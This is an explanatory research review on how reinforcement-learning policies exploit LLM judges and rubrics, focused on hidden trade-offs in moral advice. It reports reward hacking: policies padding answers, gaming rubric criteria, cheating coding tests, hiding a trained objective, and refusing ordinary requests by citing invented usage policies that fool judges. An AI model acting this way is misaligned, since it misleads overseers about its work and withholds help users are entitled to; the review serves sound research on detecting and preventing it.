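Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the judge credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. For each case, GPT-5.4 wrote one sentence explaining what the judge had failed to check, leaving out the topic, and a smaller model sorted the sentences into six types. The table gives each type's share, two of which were calculated by subtraction. The examples are invented.

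| What the judge did | Share of wrong credits (%) | What it could look like in the daughter's case |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted one of two required parts (*missing conjunct*) | 32.9 | The criterion asks for the danger and the father's loss, and the answer gives only the danger |
| Matched only the general topic | 21.1 | The answer calls the balance "difficult" and never says which side gives way |
| Inferred something the answer didn't state | 17.9 | The answer recommends taking the keys, and the judge assumes that it admits the loss |
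| Accepted a claim without its required reason, contrast or qualifier (*missing supporting element*) | 16.6 | The answer puts safety first and doesn't say why |
| Accepted a related but different idea | 8.3 | The answer recommends a gentle tone, and the judge counts that as respect for autonomy |
| Accepted too few items from a required list | 3.1 | The criterion asks for three alternatives to driving, and the answer gives one |

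When a requirement asks an answer to weigh one principle against another, a judge can miss two kinds of omission. The first is a missing conjunct, as when the answer has to say what each principle favours but only discusses safety. The second is a missing supporting element. The answer also has to give a reason for its choice and state the drawbacks, but it can recommend taking the keys, which is the most visible part of the requirement, and leave out both. These two types make up almost half of the wrong credits.

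Those shares describe the errors that occurred, not the probability that a judge will accept half of a requirement, which also depends on how many criteria have two parts. Mahmoud and colleagues used no ethical dilemmas, so that probability could be higher or lower for moral advice. The error types also come from one model's account of another model's mistakes, and that model, GPT-5.4, was on the panel that had rejected the credit.

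The mix of errors hardly changed with the subject, the stage of training or the judge, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B. The judges made these errors even though the grading prompt told them to fail an answer if it missed any part of a criterion, with an exception for lists of examples. Wang, Shi and colleagues found that telling a judge not to credit mere claims made a large difference, so instructions can work. But the judges evidently still passed many half-met requirements under this grading prompt.

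### Splitting the requirement

One remedy is to give each part its own criterion. *MoReBench* (2025), the collection of dilemmas that Zhu and Lazar re-examined, instructed philosophers to do this so that each criterion would grade a single aspect of the reasoning. A judge can check short criteria more easily, but splitting a criterion can remove what it was meant to test. "Weighs autonomy against safety" might become "mentions autonomy" and "mentions safety", and B and C meet both.

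The philosophers often kept the parts of a requirement together anyway. In one dilemma, a research leader has to decide whether to retract a paper whose results nobody can reproduce. A philosopher's criterion required the answer to consider the legal consequences and explain how they affected the reasoning. A similar criterion written by a model required it only to acknowledge the legal risks. When Zhu and Lazar had GPT-OSS-120B judge one answer against both, the answer failed the philosopher's criterion and passed the model's.

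So a judge can enforce the second half of a requirement, and the judge here was the same model that Mahmoud and colleagues used as their stronger judge. Zhu and Lazar compared 5,181 such pairs of similar criteria. Answers met the philosophers' versions 81.4 percent of the time and the models' versions 89.4 percent. In 651 pairs the answer failed only the philosopher's version, and in 236 only the model's. Other differences in wording probably explain part of the gap. The models that produced these answers also had not been trained against this judge's verdicts, so the answers had not been through the selection that kept the misleading versions of answer B.

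About 24 percent of the criteria in *MoReBench* assess how an answer brings its considerations together. On average, the models' written reasoning met fewer than half of these. If the weights are spread evenly, an answer that never connects its considerations can still earn about 76 percent of the points. That is a mediocre benchmark score, but in training it would let a policy raise its reward a long way before it had to weigh considerations against each other.

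### Correct verdicts, worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues' second finding doesn't depend on errors by the judge. They had the panel compare answers from the medical policy trained under GPT-OSS-120B with answers from the untrained model. Given the rubric, the panel's models preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts. When the same models rated the answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent. Both comparisons had a majority winner on 432 prompts, and on 304 of those the panel preferred the trained policy when it had the rubric and the untrained model when it didn't.

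The models rated the answers without the rubric, scoring several qualities from 1 to 7. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points, but it lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02. The answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims. Meeting more of the criteria had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were false, so the increase apparently came from making more claims overall.

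In the comparison without a rubric, the judging models had instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These instructions are sensible for medical advice, but they probably favoured the untrained model's shorter answers.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics mostly rewarded the policy for what it included and rarely for what it avoided. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, carried 90.2 percent of the weight, while those that check for errors or forbid something carried 8.6 percent. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, but the share of error checks and prohibitions they met fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent.

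The policy improved most on criteria that require a disclaimer, typically a recommendation to see a healthcare provider before doing anything. It met 25.6 percent of them before training and 60.4 percent afterwards. These criteria made up only 8.4 percent of the rubric's weight but accounted for about a fifth of the total gain in score. The advice is often right, but the same sentence fits nearly any medical question, so a policy can add it without working out whether this patient needs it.

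The extra criterion in the daughter's example, "states what is given up", also rewards an answer for including something. A policy could try to meet it with "every plan involves trade-offs", and a judge that matches only the topic would accept that. A criterion that forbids something might be harder to satisfy with a stock sentence. For example, a rubric could deduct points from an answer that claims to respect a wish that its plan overrides. That would catch B, but not C, which makes no such claim. Criteria that deduct points are uncommon in moral rubrics, at least in *MoReBench*, where fewer than one criterion in ten has a negative weight.

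This explanation rests on correlations, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't train a policy on a more balanced rubric to see whether its answers stayed better. They note that the effects were smaller on HealthBench, whose rubrics put 22.5 percent of their weight on errors and prohibitions. But they had trained the policy on the other rubrics, so HealthBench's balance can't explain why ratings made without any rubric fell less there. They also ran each setting only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

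### Is the addition to blame?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) finds the same reversal in medicine across three runs and offers a different explanation. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics from the collection that Mahmoud and colleagues used. Its score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria for whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user fell from 54.1 to 26.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the answers on both. In one case, the user wrote only "My baby has a fever". The policy replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required it not to bury the referral to a doctor in a long text.

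The researchers attribute the problem to the weighted sum, which lets an answer make up for a missing decision with easy points. They showed this before any training by editing 300 of the untrained model's answers and scoring them again. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9, and a paraphrase that preserved the meaning changed it by about 1.0. Removing the key advice therefore affected the reward no more than rewording did, and naming one extra item more than made up for the loss. This is the closest evidence here to an omitted trade-off, although the edit removed the recommendation rather than its downside.

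They then trained new policies on identically worded criteria and changed only how points were calculated. In one version, they grouped the criteria, and an answer earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group. The score for getting the decision right ended at 34.9 instead of 26.0, which recovers about a third of the loss. Having the judge read the whole rubric and give a single score raised it to 36.7. Shortening the answers by 42 percent raised it only to 27.1, and changing the weights left it at 25.3. The last result suggests that making "states what is given up" worth six points instead of three might not be enough.

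This is better evidence of a cause than the correlations, but it leaves most of the loss unexplained, since even the best of these versions scored far below the untrained model's 54.1. Mahmoud and colleagues could also be right that the rubrics leave out important faults. In science, regrouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points. In writing, the trained policy did better than the untrained model even with the weighted sum.

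Part of the difference between subjects may come from how much credit a rubric gives for naming an item without discussing it. In medicine, this earned 32 percent as much as adding real but unrequested content. In science it earned nothing measurable, because the criteria there required things like derivations. A moral rubric could resemble either one. A mention is enough to meet the criterion "addresses autonomy", but "explains what the father would lose and why that is acceptable" requires something closer to a derivation.

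*From Structure to Validity* (2026) found that, with the criteria and verdicts held fixed, neither a different weighting scheme nor a hierarchy of criteria made rubric scores consistently better. The design of the criteria mattered more. This seems to contradict the case against the weighted sum, but the experiment scored answers without training a policy on the scores. A formula that ranks ordinary answers well enough can still fail once training has favoured whatever earns easy points, and this can happen quickly. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* retrained its medical policies and tested them along the way, the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps.

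## Does a stronger judge solve the problem?

A stronger judge would help with some causes of conflict-insensitivity more than others. Mahmoud and colleagues found much less undeserved credit when gpt-oss-120b judged the policy than when GPT-4o-mini did. A stronger model may notice that answer B never mentions what the daughter's father would lose. But it can't award points for stating such a loss if the rubric doesn't include them, and it can't weigh a principle that isn't in its prompt.

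Even when a judge's only fault is failing to notice something, it is hard to predict which judge will be stronger in the way that matters. Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale ran the most detailed experiment on this.

### Judges that agree but teach different things

Liu and colleagues treated gpt-oss-120b's score for an answer, from 0 to 9, as the answer's true quality. They trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges to imitate these scores, using about 164,000 examples. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. Most of the reasoning judges were trained on gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores. The researchers then trained three small policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) against the judges and had gpt-oss-120b score the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

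The table compares five of the judges. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Reasons before scoring? | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Did its policies end with high scores from gpt-oss-120b? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | No | 87.8 | No |
| Qwen3-14B, given a rubric for each prompt | No | 89.7 | No |
| Qwen3-8B, trained only on the scores | Yes | 86.0 | No |
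| Qwen3-4B, trained on the reasoning too | Yes | 85.9 | Yes |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the reasoning too | Yes | 89.3 | Yes |

Agreement is almost no help in predicting the results in the last column. A developer who picked the judge with the highest agreement would have chosen the 14B model with rubrics, whose policies failed, and passed over the judge with the lowest agreement, whose policies succeeded.

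Nearly all the policies eventually earned close to the maximum score from their own judge. With judges that didn't reason, this ended in the overoptimisation described earlier. Larger judges delayed the fall in the policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b and raised their peak, but even the 14B judge didn't prevent the fall. Neither did a KL penalty at any of the four strengths Liu and colleagues tried.

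The amount of reasoning also mattered. The successful 8B judge wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning per answer. Policies trained against a version that wrote about 43 tokens did clearly worse, and those trained against a version that wrote about 200 fell in between. Policies trained against the smallest judge, which had 1.7 billion parameters, still got worse as training went on, even though that judge reasoned too.

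### What the high scorers had learned

Under the two successful judges, the policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then jumped. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 of the Llama policy's answers and found that it had stopped doing what users asked. Throughout these answers, it refused the request, cited a usage policy it had invented to forbid that particular request, and declared its refusal appropriate.

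One user had asked for a short essay about habits that lead to success, a request that no sensible policy forbids. In its written reasoning, gpt-oss-120b treated the invented rule as real, concluded that the refusal was correct and gave it 9 out of 9. Its instructions already said to mark down any answer written to win a high score. Liu and colleagues tried several stricter versions of the instructions aimed at this trick, but gpt-oss-120b was still fooled.

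GPT-4.1, also an OpenAI model, did too. In the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. On the benchmark's creative writing prompts, the Llama policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 percent of the time, which put it above Gemini 2.5 and just below o3. It scored only 39.1 percent on the harder prompts, many of which are about programming or maths. But another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 86.2 percent on those prompts, close to o3's 86.8. It had learned a related trick of making up requirements, which GPT-4.1 tended to treat as if the user had asked for them.

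The other two policies did not reach the same level on Arena-Hard, so this outcome isn't inevitable. But the Llama policy fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 without ever receiving a reward from either. It probably fooled gpt-oss-120b because the small judges had picked up that model's weaknesses along with its standards, so what worked on them also worked on gpt-oss-120b. That would explain why policies failed with gpt-oss-120b when their judges weren't trained on its reasoning. It doesn't explain GPT-4.1, which the small judges were not trained to imitate.

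These answers include claims about following rules, but they follow no real rule and give the user nothing useful. They resemble the self-praise that He and colleagues found, with an invented rule added to justify the praise.

Answer B gives the daughter usable advice but omits a real trade-off, whereas the Llama policy gives no advice and cites a nonexistent conflict between the request and a rule. The omission is also harder to notice. Someone who asks for an essay and gets a refusal knows that something went wrong, but the daughter has no obvious reason to doubt answer B.

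The invented conflict is a reason to doubt that making judges more sensitive to conflicts would fix the problem. The trick worked because gpt-oss-120b's grading allowed for a rule to outweigh a user's request. A judge that did not account for such conflicts might have marked the essay as missing.

### Random errors and repeatable ones

A test of agreement before training measures how often a judge is wrong about ordinary answers, but during training it matters more whether the policy can reproduce the errors. Suppose a judge scores 98 out of 100 answers correctly, and both mistakes are on answers with a phrase about honouring someone's wishes. This judge does well on the test but becomes unreliable once the policy puts that phrase in every answer. A judge that makes ten mistakes at random does worse on the test, but the policy can't learn to exploit them.

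*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested this with programming problems. The policy, Qwen3-4B, could earn full marks through a loophole that let it pass the tests without solving the problem. A separate judge penalized suspected cheating. With Qwen3 235B as that judge, most training runs still ended in cheating.

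For comparison, they simulated judges by taking the correct verdicts and reversing some at random. Simulated judges with 70 and 90 percent accuracy suppressed cheating at least as well as real judges that had been equally or more accurate before training. With the 90 percent judge, cheating earned 3.5 points but lost 3 of them nine times out of ten, for an average of 0.8. Honest attempts earned more, about 1.25 on average, even though the policy solved only about 35 percent of the problems. Because the judge's errors were random, no way of cheating could improve the odds of escaping the penalty.

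They also compared Qwen3 235B with three newer models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. All four judges performed similarly before training, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy as the policy adapted. The policy trained under GLM 5.1 solved 19.4 percent of the test problems without cheating, compared with 12.7 percent under Qwen3 235B. So a stronger judge helped, but testing the judges before training didn't show which one would help. Asking the judge to reason first helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse, so Liu and colleagues' result about reasoning may not apply to every judge.

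*Which Loopholes Get Found?* found an even weaker link with accuracy. In 24 training runs on maths problems, predictions that less accurate judges would be exploited more did worse than guessing. One judge was a fine-tuned version of another and was more accurate, at 97.9 percent against 93.3. Policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems, but the original in only one. The smallest judge, a specialised verifier with half a billion parameters, almost never accepted an empty answer, and no policy exploited it.

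*Exposure* was a better predictor of which pattern a policy would exploit first. It is the rate at which the starting policy writes a pattern multiplied by the rate at which the judge wrongly accepts it. In the 12 main runs where a policy exploited its judge, the first pattern it exploited always had the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs.

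A stronger judge reduces how often a phrase fools the judge, but not how often the policy writes it. Exposure is the product of these two rates. Suppose a policy writes a phrase like "honours his autonomy" in 30 percent of relevant answers, and it fools a strong judge 5 percent of the time. The exposure is 0.015. A blunt announcement that the answer meets every principle might fool a weak judge 90 percent of the time, but if only 1 percent of answers contain one, the exposure is 0.009. The familiar phrase is therefore more likely to spread, even with a much better judge. This is an extrapolation, because the patterns in the study were mostly ones like a lone bracket or an empty claim of correctness, and the researchers had to plant them in the policy before training.

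Larger judges help in some comparisons. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained tiny policies on school maths problems with judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. The table shows how often several judges accepted wrong answers from the 0.5B policy. Each judge's threshold was set to accept 80 percent of the policy's correct answers at the start.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training (%) | Wrong answers accepted late in training (%) |
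|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27 | 86 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16 | 47 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 27 | 89 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 28 | 76 |

Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger judges were harder to fool. But an OLMo-2 judge the same size as the best Qwen2.5 judge did about as badly as the 3B model. Even the best judge accepted nearly half of the wrong answers by the end of training, and the policy hadn't measurably improved at maths. In one answer the best judge accepted, a larger policy got every step right except the last, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

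These judges are small by current standards, and a frontier model would catch the error in that sum. It is less clear that one would catch the fault in the daughter's case, where every recommendation is sound and the only fault is an omission.

### Blind spots that judges share

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested whether another judge will catch what one judge misses. The study trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts about its answers to school maths problems. Its accuracy stayed at about 20 percent throughout training because it had to answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning, but the share of its answers that it judged correct rose from 72 to 94 percent.

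Zhou then tested the policy's wrong answers on judges that had not been used in training. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 48 percent of the wrong answers written before training and 57 percent of those written after. The rate rose from 76 to 92 percent for Gemma-3-12B and from 57 to 77 percent for the larger Qwen3-14B. The policy had learned to write wrong answers that looked right to judges in general.

Requiring judges from three families to agree didn't solve this. All three still accepted 55 percent of the wrong answers, up from 44 percent before training. Their mistakes overlapped, and they all accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if they had erred independently. Training the policy to satisfy all three at once raised the share of wrong answers they all accepted from 41 to 73 percent. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which again took no part in the training, rose from 56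 to 85 percent.

Zhou suggests this happens because all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. If so, making an answer more plausible makes every judge more likely to favour it, and no way of counting their votes can separate plausible wrong answers from right ones. A compliance cue could work the same way. If several judges all take "honours his autonomy" as a sign of respect, their unanimous verdict is little better evidence than one judge's verdict. This also limits what a reference panel can show.

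When the policy could reason normally and got most answers right, the judge's pass rate exceeded the policy's accuracy by roughly 9 to 13 percentage points, compared with 74 in the restricted format. Because the pass rate can't exceed 100 percent, this gap can't be larger than the share of wrong answers. That limit may offer less protection in moral advice, where a policy can give sound advice every time and still omit the trade-off every time.

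Newer judges also share blind spots. Wong and colleagues trained policies under Qwen3 235B, and the judge's accuracy fell by 43 percent during training. They then showed the policies' programs to the other three judges, whose accuracy fell by 30 to 34 percent, although the policies had never trained against them. Wong and colleagues note that stronger judges or better prompts might have done better.

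### Where a judge did prevent it

A better judge has also worked in some cases. Wong and colleagues trained the same small policy to write biographies, rewarding it for detail, accuracy and overall quality. The policy learned to add many facts, true or not, because the gain in detail outweighed the loss in accuracy. An ordinary judge with a penalty made no difference. A more capable judge with a lower threshold for suspicion, together with easier training prompts, cut the rate of this behaviour by 86 percentage points, effectively eliminating it. Restoring either the weaker judge or the higher threshold removed much of the benefit.

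A similar combination worked in a medical chat task, where the policy had learned to agree with patients' wrong guesses about their diagnosis. It reduced this agreement to the level seen in a policy trained without any reward for agreeing, with no loss of performance.

These results are encouraging, but a well-informed judge can recognise both faults, a false fact and agreement with a wrong diagnosis, from what the answer says. Fox and colleagues found that judges were much worse at noticing what was missing from a clinical note. A lower threshold also means more false alarms, and many answers have no drawback worth mentioning.

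Zhou made a judge much harder to fool without using a bigger model. Qwen3-4B accepted 71.9 percent of the wrong answers when it was only told to recompute the problem and reject the answer if uncertain, but 1.2 percent when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. In a stricter version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer. When that version was used as the reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three training runs.

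Committing to an answer first works only if the judge can solve the problem itself. On programming tasks, it helped judges with 8 billion parameters or more but made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge worse. The method also needs answers that can be matched exactly, and two good replies to the daughter will hardly ever match. A judge could list what the father stands to lose before it reads the reply, and Zhu and Lazar's results suggest it would do this well. But it would still have to decide whether a phrase in the reply counts as admitting that loss.

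### When a policy learns to please judges in general

The policies described so far learned tricks that had earned them rewards. A policy could also learn more broadly to exploit a judge's errors, including ones that had never earned it a reward. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic built a model to do this.

They made up 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. For example, reward models were said to prefer recipes that contain chocolate, however unsuitable, and to penalise answers that tell users to see a doctor. A model that exploits the second error leaves out advice that users may need. The training had two stages:

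1. The model read invented research papers, blog posts and company memos that described all 52 errors as real.
2. The researchers trained it to exploit 47 of them, first with example answers and then with reinforcement learning on a simulated reward model that had those 47 errors.

After the first stage, the model exploited the errors about as rarely as an ordinary model. After the second, it exploited the 47 errors much more often, and also the five that the researchers had held back. It also exploited errors that it learned about during a conversation. In one test, the model read several news articles, including one about reward models giving higher scores to answers with code blocks. It then answered a question about solar panels, which another article covered, and put part of its answer in a pointless code block.

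The model that Marks and colleagues built would adopt a new phrase because an article says that judges like it. A policy that has only picked up the habit of writing "honours his autonomy" would keep writing it, but wouldn't adopt a new phrase for that reason.

The researchers instilled this objective deliberately by writing the documents, demonstrating the behaviour and rewarding it. They also trained the model to conceal what it was doing. The experiment therefore shows that such a model can exist, but not how often ordinary training produces one. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three with access to the training data found it, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

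Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B and released the model and its training data. Instead of reinforcement learning, they used a simpler method that trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. The exploitation again spread to the held-back errors, but not when they trained the model only on high-scoring answers, so the contrast with low-scoring answers may have caused this spread.

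Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the same pattern of internal activity appeared when the model exploited quite different errors, for example by recommending films or adding needless decimal places. The pattern appeared again when the model read the invented documents. This suggests that the habits share a mechanism, although the pattern also appeared in ordinary technical text.

Neither experiment shows that a policy rewarded for exploiting one error will discover others by itself, because the model had read about every error, either in the documents beforehand or in the conversation. Much of this information about real judges is already public in papers on the internet, and future policies will probably learn from it before reinforcement learning begins. Nobody has yet tested whether ordinary rewards from a flawed judge would then be enough to make a policy act on what it has read.

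## How can one tell that a trained policy is leaving out trade-offs?

Searching an answer's text won't reveal that it left out a trade-off, so developers need test questions for which people have worked out in advance what an honest answer would concede. They can put some of these questions to the judge before training starts, which takes much less work than discovering the problem in a finished policy.

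### Testing the judge with matched answers

The simplest test uses pairs like answers A and B to the daughter whose father won't stop driving, which give the same advice although only A states the cost. The developer writes such a pair for each of $n$ questions that contain a conflict, has the judge score every answer, and averages the gap:

$$D_{\text{conflict}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[J(x_i,A_i)-J(x_i,B_i)\right]$$

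The scores should come from whatever supplies the reward in training. If that is a preference model, testing the judge behind it isn't enough, since the preference model may have averaged away distinctions that the judge made.

A positive gap could mean that the judge gives higher scores to any answer with a caveat. To check, the developer repeats the test on questions without a conflict, such as how to jump-start the father's car, and adds a needless caveat to one answer in each pair. $D_{\text{plain}}$ is the average gap on these questions. The table shows four invented judges.

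| Judge | $D_{\text{conflict}}$ | $D_{\text{plain}}$ | Difference | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Ignores the extra sentence everywhere |
| Q | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | Likes caveats whether or not they are needed |
| R | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.15 | Rewards a stated cost where it matters |
| S | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.10 | Notices the conflict, but a general dislike of caveats cancels the credit |

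The difference between the two gaps measures sensitivity to conflict rather than a general preference for caveats. Developers also need to look at both gaps themselves, because judge S does well on the difference but would still give a policy no extra reward for candor, since it scores A and B the same on questions where principles conflict.

Stating a downside also makes an answer longer and usually gloomier, and either could change the score. To control for length, the developer can add a sentence to B that repeats part of the plan. To control for tone, the developer can write a warm and a flat version of each answer and compare only answers with the same tone. The stated downside should avoid phrases like "I'm not sure", since Fein and colleagues found that reward models penalise that wording in itself. The developer should also compare A with answer C.

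Small gaps take many pairs to detect. When Zheng and colleagues reworded travel plans, the judges' scores varied with a standard deviation of about 0.09 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. If scores vary as much here, and independently for the two answers in a pair, detecting a gap of 0.02 four times out of five takes roughly 290 to 530 pairs at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting a gap of 0.10 takes about two dozen. Since a lead of 0.02 can matter in training, finding no difference in a test of twenty pairs is weak evidence that no important gap exists.

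### Attacking the rubric

Handwritten pairs cover only the omissions their writers thought of. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to look for others. Developers increasingly use rubrics written by AI models for training, and the paper tested whether a dishonest answer could score as well as an honest one on such rubrics.

Their 169 tasks are impossible in the sense that the question demands a conclusion that the supplied documents don't support, so an honest answer has to say so. In 41 of them, credible sources contradict each other. Qin and colleagues call these "objective conflicts", although the clash is between facts and not between principles. Each task has a *certificate*, which lists what an honest answer must acknowledge and what it must not claim. The test has four steps:

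1. A model reads the question and the documents, but not the certificate, and writes a rubric.
2. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible, honest or not.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 uses the rubric to score this answer and an honest one prepared earlier.
4. Claude Opus 5, now acting as a checker, compares the attacking answer with the certificate.

The attack succeeds if its answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest answer.

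One question required a single probability, with no hedging, that the drug ivermectin prevents certain Covid-19 outcomes. The documents reported no prevention trials and gave no such probability. The rubric gave full marks on prevention for "0.0%", as though a lack of trials proved that the drug had no effect. The attacker gave that figure and scored 100 out of 100. The honest answer, which explained that the documents didn't support any figure, scored 36. Thirty points were for giving a number without uncertain language, and under the rubric's notes, an answer that declined to give a number got none of them.

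On 150 of the tasks, the attacker succeeded against 8 to 26 percent of rubrics, depending on which of 11 models had written them. On 45 tasks chosen for their difficulty, it succeeded against 36 to 98 percent. It never succeeded on those 45 when the rubric came directly from the certificate, so a better rubric was possible. It succeeded 64 percent of the time against a generic rubric that asked for decisive answers and penalised hedging, and the rubrics from seven of the 11 models did no better. Qin and colleagues suggest that detailed criteria can show an attacker how to succeed.

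The same design would also work for hidden trade-offs. A certificate for the daughter's question would require an answer to say that her father loses his independence against his will, and the attacker would try to score well without saying it. But the result would depend heavily on the model that checks answers against certificates. Qin and colleagues changed only that model, keeping 45 rubrics, the attacking answers and their scores fixed. The attacks' success rate was 33 percent with Claude Opus 5, 67 percent with Gemini-3.8-flash and 76 percent with GPT-5.6-sol. Models would probably disagree at least as much about whether a gently worded sentence counts as admitting a loss.

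An attacker told to cheat also differs from a policy in training. In a smaller experiment without an attacker, Claude Sonnet wrote five answers to each of 18 difficult tasks without seeing the rubric. On 13 tasks, at least one answer was honest. An honest answer scored highest on all 13, or on 12 if ties are counted in favor of the dishonest answer. On the other five tasks, every answer was dishonest, so no rubric could have picked an honest one. A rubric that an attacker can beat may therefore still work well on ordinary answers, at least until training changes what those answers look like.

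Qin and colleagues used another 48 tasks, which did have an answer, to check that rubrics weren't simply rewarding refusals. The correct answer ranked first in all 144 comparisons. The generic rubric passed too, so this check doesn't distinguish good rubrics from bad ones. The jump-starting questions could be similarly uninformative if the needless caveats are so silly that any judge would reject them.

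### Who decides that there was a conflict?

All these tests need a list of questions in which principles conflict, and people should compile it. If a panel of AI models compiled it, the list would omit any conflict the models overlook, and a judge that overlooks the same conflicts would pass. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their panel of frontier models may share failures with the judges it checks.

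People can label answers quite consistently when they know what to look for. In Wang and colleagues' study of planted cues, five of the paper's authors labelled 120 answers by whether a given cue was absent, emerging or dominant. They practised on separate examples first, then worked without seeing the training step, the score or each other's labels. Any two gave the same label 85 percent of the time. The five split on 35 answers, and all but one of these splits were between neighbouring labels. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.897, where 1 is perfect agreement.

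The labelling procedure is worth copying, but labellers may not agree as closely about missing trade-offs. Self-praise and repeated use of the word "empower" are fairly easy to spot. Deciding whether the daughter needed to hear about her father's independence takes judgment about what matters to her, and models that graded the importance of medical facts for Fox and colleagues barely agreed without a written rubric. It would probably help to ask labellers separately whether two principles favour different actions and whether knowing about the trade-off could change what this person does. Developers should report questions on which the labellers disagree as a separate group, because dropping them would leave only the obvious conflicts.

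A developer might want a model to label the thousands of answers that training produces, after checking its labels against people's on a small sample. Qin and colleagues checked their main checker, Claude Opus, this way, and it agreed with one author on 38 of 40 answers. Despite this agreement, changing the checker later doubled the success rate on the 45 difficult tasks. A sample of 40 is too small to show which checker is right, especially with only one human rater.

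### Following the policy through training

During training, the developer can put the same questions to the policy at regular checkpoints and count how many answers to conflict questions state a trade-off. *Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful way to code such answers. The researchers told five small to mid-sized models to play two opposing roles at once, with equal authority and no rule for choosing between them. The models answered 20 questions for each of eight pairs of roles, including buyer and seller, and deontologist and utilitarian. DeepSeek-v3.2 then coded whether each answer acknowledged the conflict, how the answer resolved it, and which role the answer favoured on a scale from −2 to +2.

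When asked directly whether the two roles were compatible, the models acknowledged the conflict 72 percent of the time. In their ordinary answers, they stated it explicitly only 22 percent of the time. Another 36 percent of answers mentioned some tension, and 42 percent mentioned no tension. Of the answers that appeared to compromise, 35 percent leaned towards one role, and in the buyer and seller pair, 62 percent leaned towards the buyer.

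The 72 percent figure is less reliable than the others because Lee and colleagues wrote only one direct question for each pair of roles. A clash between assigned roles also differs from a moral conflict in a user's own life. But the results show that models can leave most conflicts unstated before any further training on a particular judge. A low rate of stated trade-offs is therefore weak evidence against the judge, and developers should look at how the rate changes during training.

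Coding for hidden trade-offs needs more detail. Answer C, with its stock sentence about a difficult balance, would count as mentioning some tension. An answer that says safety and autonomy can't both be satisfied would count as explicit, even if it never says what the father loses. Developers should separately count the answers that fully state the cost, because a combined count can hide a decline. If those answers fell from 40 to 15 percent of the total while vague mentions of tension rose from 20 to 45 percent, the combined share would stay at 60 percent.

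The wording of the test also has to stay the same between checkpoints, or a developer could mistake an effect of new wording for an effect of training. Lee and colleagues used total variation distance to compare how answers resolved the conflict under different prompts. This distance is 0 if the mix of resolutions is identical and 1 if there is no overlap. It averaged 0.032 between paraphrases of one prompt and 0.283 between prompts that presented the two roles differently, for example as one combined role or as two separate ones.

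Compliance cues need to be counted in answers to all questions, including those without a conflict. If phrases about dignity start to appear in answers about jump-starting a car, the policy has learned to use them even where they are irrelevant. Matching simple word patterns is enough for most of the counting. Wang and colleagues used this method and excluded matches that came naturally with the task, such as ordinary numbered lists. Counting cues separately in the highest-scoring answers helps show what the judge is rewarding. Because good advice often contains such phrases anyway, the counts should be compared with those for the untrained policy's answers to the same questions.

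A third measure is whether the recommendation changes when the stakes are reversed. The developer can rewrite the daughter's question so that her father has had no near misses, has just passed a driving assessment and lives miles from the nearest bus. A policy that weighs safety against autonomy should now give different advice. If the advice changes but the phrase "honours his autonomy" appears in both answers, the daughter can't tell from it what the policy decided. If the advice stays the same, the policy may be putting safety first whatever the facts, which is a more serious fault than failing to mention the trade-off.

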